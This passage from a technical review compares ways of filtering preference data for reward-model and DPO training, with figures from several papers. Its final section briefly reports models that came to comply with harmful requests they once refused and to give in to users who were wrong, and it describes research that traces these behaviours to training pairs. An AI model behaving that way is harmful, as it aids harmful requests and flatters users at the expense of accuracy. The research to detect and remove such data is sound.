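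A separate comparison on the human-labelled HelpSteer3 is more useful. Compared with training on the whole dataset, keeping only large-gap pairs lowered the average score by 1.08 points for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Keeping every pair whose label agreed with the reward model raised it by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen. These differences are small and come from single runs, but the losses from keeping only large-gap pairs fit what Yu and colleagues found.

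### Curation of 40 million pairs

In the largest filtering project so far, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million to train reward models. They measured how often these models picked the better answer on seven benchmarks, so their results don't show how the same data would affect a chat model.

They began with a small set of pairs that people reviewed carefully, using search engines to check facts and running code to see if it worked. They trained a reward model, found the reviewed pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in the unreviewed data. Several LLM judges then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-reviewed pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs.

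The best reward model from those rounds was the first check on the remaining millions of pairs. Liu and colleagues kept a pair if the model agreed with its label. Otherwise, the LLM judges decided, guided again by human-checked examples. Liu and colleagues also checked for agreement with a reward model trained only on the human-checked labels.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve the initial reward model, whereas adding filtered pairs kept improving it. The gain depended on who judged the pairs. In a smaller test, filtering by LLM judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the LLM judges similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using them unaided.

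People also needed help to judge well. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and 74.2 when they used the full procedure, which included search and other tools.

When Liu and colleagues flipped the labels of discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, the average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. One likely reason this result differs from PrefCleanBench's is that human-checked examples made the judges more accurate, so more of the discarded labels were wrong. Another is that a reward model only has to learn which answer is better. It can learn something useful from two bad answers that are correctly ranked, while a chat model may learn to write like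 the bad answer marked as chosen.

### When the judge shares the data's bias

Any filter that uses a judge or reward model worsens a dataset's bias toward a spurious feature if the judge shares that bias. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 60 of 100 pairs, and the judge tends to score long answers higher. Its ranking contradicts the label in 10% of the pairs where the chosen answer is longer and 30% of those where it is shorter. Removing these leaves 54 pairs where the chosen answer is longer and 28 where it is shorter. The chosen answer is now longer in 66% of pairs, so length predicts the label better than before. The data still looks cleaner, because the judge's ranking matches every remaining label.

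This is a realistic worry. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognise the better answer when style favours that answer, favours neither, or favours the worse one. Liu and colleagues report results for four of the six reward models that voted in PrefCleanBench. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each ranked correctly. For comparison, it includes the best reward model trained only on the 26 million filtered pairs.

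| Reward model | Style helps | Neutral | Style misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

When style favoured the worse answer, the four voters did about as well as chance, and two of them did worse. A vote can't correct a bias that most of the voters share. Three of the six voters also started from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Yeh and Li chose their committee from a popular leaderboard, and Liu and colleagues found that 16 of its 20 best reward models had the same base model or were trained on very similar data. The committee's errors are therefore far from independent, and its flags are less reliable than the calculated 97%.

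The same bias can affect the final scores. QRM, which Yeh and Li used to check their results, is a smaller model related to one of the voting models. They also used OffsetBias, a reward model trained on data meant to counteract such biases, and it ranked the majority vote first on all four datasets. This is somewhat reassuring, but OffsetBias ranked only 56.9% of the RM-Bench pairs correctly when style was misleading.

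UltraMix relies even more heavily on one reward model, which checks the labels, sets the cut-off for chosen answers and decides between duplicates. Its results are more convincing because most of its benchmarks compare an answer with a known solution or run a program, so length and formatting alone don't raise the score. Developers can improve the filter in the same way for mathematics and code, by checking whether the chosen answer is correct instead of asking a judge which answer looks better.

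Even an unbiased judge would miss harm that doesn't show in any single pair. Djuhera and colleagues removed the pairs whose labels contradicted the reward model's scores, but training on the rest of Code-Preference-Pairs still lowered the Llama model's ARC-Challenge score by more than nine points. The reward model's scores matched the label of every remaining pair, so checking pairs one at a time gave no grounds for removing any of them.

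## Filters fitted to the model being trained

Reward-gap and voting filters keep or reject the same pairs whichever model will be trained on them. But training on Code-Preference-Pairs lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ARC-Challenge score by almost ten points without lowering Qwen 2.5 7B's, so the harm a pair does can depend on the model. Several newer filters therefore score each pair with the model the developer wants to train, or with a copy of it.

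### Pairs that are too hard

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that a pair can have a correct label and still be too hard for a model to learn from. They count a pair as learned at the training step after which the pair's DPO margin stays above 0.4. They trained each of four models ten times on different samples of UltraFeedback, and recorded this step for 300 held-out pairs. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, so some pairs seem to be harder than others.

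Tracking every pair through training takes a lot of compute, so the Selective DPO filter estimates difficulty with less. It splits the dataset at random into two halves, runs DPO on each half separately, and computes each pair's DPO loss with the model that was not trained on it. A high loss means that this model ranks the pair wrongly or only barely correctly. The filter does this for three random splits, which takes six training runs, and averages each pair's three losses to get its difficulty. It then keeps the easiest pairs and presents them from easy to hard.

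Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 27.1%, while DPO on all the pairs raised it to 15.1%. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 6.2% to 24.9% with the easiest half and to 18.2% with all the pairs. Gao and colleagues took the figures for DPO on all the pairs from another paper, but they also ran a controlled comparison on four models and two datasets, and leaving out the hard pairs helped every time. The order of the remaining pairs made little difference.

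They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a small dataset to check whether those pairs were simply mislabelled. Performance still fell when training reached them. But reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong, so a third or even half of the hard pairs could still have been mislabelled.

The best evidence that a pair's difficulty depends on the model comes from three sizes of Qwen 2.5. Gao and colleagues trained each on the same roughly 7,000 pairs, ordered from easy to hard, and scored the models during training with a reward model. The 3-billion-parameter model scored highest after 64% of the pairs and the 14-billion-parameter model after 81%. The pairs between those two points apparently helped the larger model and harmed the smaller one.

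However, the harder pairs also came later in training, and small models may tolerate less training. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on over-optimization, the smallest model deteriorated soonest even though the pairs weren't ordered by difficulty. Another result suggests that the difficulty ranking depends mostly on the data. When Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking, it did only slightly worse than with its own ranking.

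### A filter that lowers mathematics scores

Selective DPO improved chat at some cost to mathematics. These are the GSM8K scores after training on UltraFeedback:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.71 | 30.40 | 14.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.43 | 82.79 | 80.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.57 | 54.81 | 48.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.93 | 44.43 | 43.67 |

All four models scored lower after training on the filtered data than on the full data, and three ended below their starting scores. The drops for Qwen and Llama are small enough to be due to chance, but Mistral's is not.

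Gao and colleagues give two reasons for Mistral's loss. Mathematics pairs tend to be hard, so the filter removed many of them. The test also requires the final number to follow a particular marker, and the trained model often gave the right answer in a conversational style without the marker. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.58, which fits both explanations, because the extra pairs could have restored either the skill or the format. Regrading the same answers with a program that accepts any format would show how much of the loss came from formatting.

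A filter can therefore make a model worse by changing the mix of subjects in the data, even if every pair it removes is poor for chat. Gao and colleagues suggest using AlpacaEval 2 to tune the share of pairs to keep, but that benchmark would not reveal such a loss. Counting the mathematics and coding pairs before and after filtering would at least give a warning. Djuhera and colleagues had to add such pairs back to UltraMix after applying their own filter.

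### How influence functions work

Difficulty measures how quickly a model learns a pair, but not whether learning it improves the model on anything else. Testing that directly means training the model with and without the pair and comparing the results on a separate validation set. Doing this for every pair in a dataset of 48,908 would take 48,909 training runs, one on the full dataset and one with each pair left out.

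An influence function estimates the answer from gradients. Let $\ell(d)$ be the loss on pair $d$, $L_{\text{val}}$ the average loss on the validation set, and $\eta$ the size of a training step. A step on $d$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(d)$, so for a small step

$$L_{\text{val}}(\text{after}) \approx L_{\text{val}}(\text{before}) - \eta\, I(d), \qquad I(d) = \nabla L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell(d)$$

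Training on a pair $d$ lowers the validation loss if its influence $I(d)$ is positive and raises the loss if it is negative. For example, in a model with only two parameters and a validation gradient of $(2, 1)$, a pair with the gradient $(1, -1)$ has an influence of $2 - 1 = 1$, so a step of size 0.1 lowers the validation loss by about 0.1. A pair with the gradient $(-1, 1)$ has an influence of $-1$, so the same step size raises the loss by about 0.1.

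A pair's influence changes as the model trains and differs between models, because the gradients do. With DPO, a pair has high influence if the model has not yet learned it and its contrast between chosen and rejected answers points in the same direction as the typical contrast in the validation set.

### Why the middle may be best

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that, surprisingly, the pairs with the highest influence were not the best to train on. They took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback and ran DPO on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. After each pass over the data, they sorted the training pairs by influence into three equal groups and continued training on each group separately.

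With the low-influence group, the loss on the test pairs rose and the average margin fell below zero. With the middle group, the loss fell steadily and the margin grew. With the high-influence group, the loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing.

The average loss and the average margin can both rise if a few pairs improve a lot while others get worse. Suppose two test pairs each have a margin of 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.47. If one margin rises to 4 and the other falls to −1, the average margin triples to 1.5, but the average loss rises to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high-influence pairs made the models overfit, so their truncated influence function keeps only pairs whose influence lies between a lower and an upper cut-off.

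They argue that validation labels are imperfect, so a pair that fits them extremely well may be fitting their errors. But the middle group may also have done well because it moved the models less. Pairs with large gradients tend to have very positive or very negative influence, while pairs that the model has already learned have small weights and end up near the middle. Measuring how far each group moved the model from its starting point would help separate these explanations.

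The calculation itself is also open to some doubt. The original influence function multiplies one of the gradients by the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. Zhang and colleagues left this matrix out, as others had before them, because it is far too large to compute for a language model.

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested this shortcut on a reward model with a billion parameters, trained on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries with human labels. Removing the pairs that the shortcut marked as most harmful was no better than removing pairs at random. An approximation that kept the Hessian did slightly better, but its 1.5-point gain in accuracy after removing 10% of the pairs was not statistically significant. The shortcut was good at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing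 the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model to random guessing. A filter that discards both extremes would discard many of these helpful pairs.

### A five-minute substitute

Even without the Hessian, computing the influence of 5,000 pairs on Llama-3.2-1B took almost ten hours on one H100 graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that need no gradients. To calculate the first, they train a copy of the model on the validation set and subtract the copy's loss on a pair from the original model's:

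$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta; d) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}}; d)$$

If the copy takes a single step, so that $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{val}}$, its loss on the pair falls by about $\eta\nabla L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell(d)$. LossDiff is then approximately $\eta\, I(d)$, so it ranks the pairs in about the same order as influence does. In practice the copy takes many steps, which makes the approximation less accurate. LossDiff's correlation with influence was 0.77 for the Qwen model early in training.

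The second score is the DPO margin, which Zhang and colleagues call the implicit reward margin (IRM). Its correlation with influence reached 0.67 for the Llama model but fell to 0.06 by the fifth pass over the data, so it works only near the start of training.

The combined filter, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair if both scores fall in the middle of their ranges. A developer trains the model briefly on all the pairs, trains the copy on the validation set, scores every pair with both models, and retrains on the pairs the filter keeps. Scoring the 5,000 pairs took five minutes, not counting training the two models. For the full 48,908 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scoring took a little over two hours.

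Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on UltraFeedback, using a fifth of the pairs as the validation set. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the DPO-trained model to the starting model on AlpacaEval's prompts, with ties counted as half a win. For each model, every filter, including the random one, kept the same share of the pairs, which ranged from 52% to 64% depending on the model.

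| Model | All pairs | Random | GPT-4's ratings | Reward model | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.41 | 75.93 | 81.09 | 83.76 | 87.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.85 | 64.12 | 63.81 | 69.35 | 71.52 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 67.05 | 64.03 | 67.10 | 70.91 | 76.03 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66.17 | 68.16 | 70.96 | 70.83 | 76.43 |
| Pythia 410M | 73.51 | 76.62 | 79.81 | 80.64 | 85.16 |

LossDiff-IRM did best for all five models, and the results for random selections show that training on fewer pairs doesn't explain its advantage. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 13.58% over training on all the pairs. In absolute terms, the average gain is about 8.9 percentage points across the five models, four sets of prompts and two training methods, DPO and SLiC, which stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches 1.

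Even training on all the pairs improved every model by this measure. The experiment didn't test mathematics, coding or knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the filter prevents a loss of ability. The judge was told to ignore length but may still have preferred longer answers.

According to the abstract, a pair that benefits one model may also harm another. Two results support this indirectly, but neither shows the same pairs helping one model and harming another. The filter chose different pairs for different models, with more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's ratings, which don't depend on the model being trained, lowered Qwen3's win rate on another set of 80 questions from 62.14% to 52.19%.

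A more relevant test trained two of the models only on the pairs the filter had discarded. Llama still won 61.15% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, and Qwen3 won 58.33%. Qwen3 fell below 50% only on the set of 80 questions, where it won 46.88%, a shortfall that could easily be chance. By this measure, the discarded pairs were less useful than the others but did little or no harm.

The filter also depends on the validation set, which here came from UltraFeedback and was labeled by GPT-4, as the training data was. Flipping 40% of the validation labels at random lowered Llama's win rate from 87.08% to 80.37%, which was still higher than the win rate after training on all the pairs. But the filter can't detect a bias that the training and validation labels share, such as a preference for long answers.

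### A filter for general ability

Unlike these filters, BALIGN, from Kim and colleagues, is designed to preserve the abilities that a model already has. It gives each pair three risk scores and keeps the pairs with the lowest total.

The first score uses the reference margin, which compares how probable the starting model finds the two answers per token:

$$\Delta p = \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

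If $\Delta p$ is large and positive, the model already favours the chosen answer and has little to learn from the pair. DPO still updates the model on such a pair, because every pair starts with a margin of zero. If $\Delta p$ is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong preference for the rejected answer, which may take a large change to the parameters. Kim and colleagues count both cases as risky but, for Llama, give positive values three times the weight of negative ones.

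The second score is the difference in length between the two answers. To see why it might matter, let $n_w$ and $n_l$ be the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ their average gains per token since training began. The chosen answer's total gain minus the rejected answer's is $n_w r_w - n_l r_l$. Writing each quantity as the average of the two answers plus or minus half their difference gives

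$$n_w r_w - n_l r_l = \underbrace{\bar r\,(n_w - n_l)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\bar n\,(r_w - r_l)}_{\text{quality}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r_w$ and $r_l$, and $\bar n$ is the average of $n_w$ and $n_l$.

Suppose a chosen answer has 400 tokens and a gain of 0.012 per token, while the rejected answer has 200 tokens and a gain of 0.008 per token. The total gains are 4.8 and 1.6, a difference of 3.2. The length term is $0.01 \times 200 = 2.0$ and the quality term is $300 \times 0.004 = 1.2$, so length accounts for more than 60% of the difference. If both answers had 300 tokens, the same gains per token would give a difference of only 1.2.

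The quality term doesn't measure only quality, since a difference in gains per token can also come from style. The direction of the length term also depends on the sign of $\bar r$. DPO often makes both answers less likely, so $\bar r$ is negative and a longer chosen answer lowers the margin. The formula shows how length can dominate the training signal, but whether this makes the model lose abilities needs to be tested by experiment.

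Suppose the starting model gives this pair's chosen answer an average log-probability of −1.1 per token and the rejected answer −1.5. Then $\Delta p$ is 0.4, and the first risk score for Llama is $0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.30$. If the labels were reversed, it would be $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.10$. The length score is $0.5 \times 200 = 100$ either way.

The third score measures how closely the vocabulary of the prompt and chosen answer matches that of general-ability datasets, giving rare words more weight. Kim and colleagues expect pairs whose vocabulary differs from those datasets to interfere less with existing skills. BALIGN rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset before adding the scores together.

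### Testing the three scores

Kim and colleagues tested each score separately on HH-RLHF, whose labels come from people. They sorted the pairs by the score, divided them into five equal groups, and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each group. The table shows forgetting $F$, the fall in the average of MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K. It also shows the gain in preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

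| Group | Reference margin: $F$ | Accuracy gain | Length: $F$ | Accuracy gain | Similarity: $F$ | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

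All the groups were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the differences. The model lost 3.48 points of general ability when trained on the fifth of the pairs with the most extreme reference margins, and it learned the least about preferences from them. Large differences in length were also associated with more forgetting. Similarity to general-ability text did not predict forgetting, contrary to the argument for including it, but the model learned less about preferences from pairs that resembled such text.

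For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues used each filter to select 5% of the data and trained two assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, separately on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. The first four numeric columns show $F$, and the last shows the average gain in preference accuracy across the four settings.

| Training pairs | Llama, helpful | Llama, harmless | Qwen, helpful | Qwen, harmless | Accuracy gain |
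|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 | 5.42 | 2.31 | 1.49 | 6.0 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 0.70 | 3.9 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 5.18 | 5.41 | 2.19 | 3.42 | 7.1 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 6.8 |

Training on all the pairs lowered general ability in every setting, so these experiments directly test whether filtering prevents a loss. BALIGN avoided most of it and kept the whole gain in preference accuracy.

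But training on a random 5% of the helpfulness pairs removed about two thirds of the loss by itself. Three passes over all the pairs take about 1,030 training steps, and three passes over 5% of them take about 50, so the model has much less opportunity to change. The learning rate was also ten times the rate at which three passes over UltraFeedback harmed the early Tülu 3 model. Kim and colleagues varied $\beta$ and found that BALIGN kept its advantage, but they didn't report runs on the full data with a lower learning rate. Lowering it might have avoided much of the loss without any filter.

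It is also less certain than it looks that BALIGN preserves ability better than random selection. Models trained on BALIGN's pairs lost 0.6 points on average, and those trained on random pairs lost 1.25. About four fifths of that difference comes from HumanEval, where the BALIGN models solved between zero and nine more of the 164 tasks. The difference in preference accuracy is much more convincing, because each test set contains more than 2,300 pairs. The safest reading is that BALIGN's pairs teach a model more about preferences than random pairs do, without causing more forgetting.

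Selective DPO did surprisingly badly. The 5% of the data it selected caused almost as much forgetting as the full dataset in three settings and more than twice as much in the fourth. The pairs that are easiest to learn may be those with an obvious clue to the label, such as length, because a model that learns the clue from one half of a dataset can use it on the other half. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their filter favours longer answers. But they kept at least half of the data in their own experiments, so this comparison tests a much more extreme version of their filter.

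### What each filter needs

The three filters differ in the extra data and computation they require, and in how their developers tested them.

| | LossDiff-IRM | Selective DPO | BALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra data | 12,227 validation pairs | None | Text from general-ability datasets |
| Extra training | Two short runs | Six runs on half the data | None |
| Largest dataset tested | 48,908 pairs | About 61,000 pairs | 43,835 pairs |
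| Source of the labels | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | People |
| Largest model tested | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Tests of general ability | None | Six | Five |

BALIGN needs the least compute of the three filters, because the starting model only has to process each pair once. However, the developer has to know which abilities to protect. Kim and colleagues drew the general-ability text from the kinds of datasets they later tested on, so the results don't show whether the filter protects other abilities. BALIGN is also the only one of the three meant to prevent a loss of ability, but they did not test it on synthetic labels.

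The filters also differ in which pairs they keep. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) favour pairs for which a reward model sees a large gap but the model in training still has a small margin, reasoning that the model in training has the most left to learn from them. Selective DPO would discard many of these pairs as too hard. Zhang and colleagues compared the method from Huang and colleagues with LossDiff-IRM. For Qwen3 8B on AlpacaEval, the method from Huang and colleagues scored 71.11% and LossDiff-IRM scored 71.52%, but for Llama, LossDiff-IRM led by 87.08% to 80.88%.

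These experiments are small by current standards. The Olmo 3 team trained on several times as many pairs, and Djuhera and colleagues tested their model-independent filters on mixtures of up to 190,000 pairs. For larger synthetic datasets, the evidence comes from tracing an unwanted behaviour back to the pairs that caused it.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes such a search by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests it previously refused. The researchers used a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activations, to find the pairs responsible. Removing those pairs and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple probes approximate a form of influence function, which gives a theoretical reason why this can work. On a real post-training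 dataset, the probes were competitive with influence functions at filtering out unsafe data and ran 20 times faster.

Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* extends the approach to models with up to 70 billion parameters and to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the Olmo models. DPO on either Dolci or the Tülu 3 pairs improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. The method can also find changes that nobody had thought to test. For example, according to the Allen Institute (Ai2), one group of pairs had made Olmo more likely to comply with requests for fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

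Such searches often fail. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports tests on Olmo's SFT data with LLM judges, probes and gradient-based methods related to influence functions. For most behaviours, none of them beat removing data at random. For example, removing the 10% of documents that a method ranked as most responsible for the phrase "Your feelings are valid" did not make the model say it less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling". The methods did work when the researchers had mixed in a separate batch of harmful data.

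Filtering out a behaviour is much harder when many pairs each encourage it slightly. Blank and colleagues found this when they tried to stop Olmo 3 from giving in to users who were wrong.
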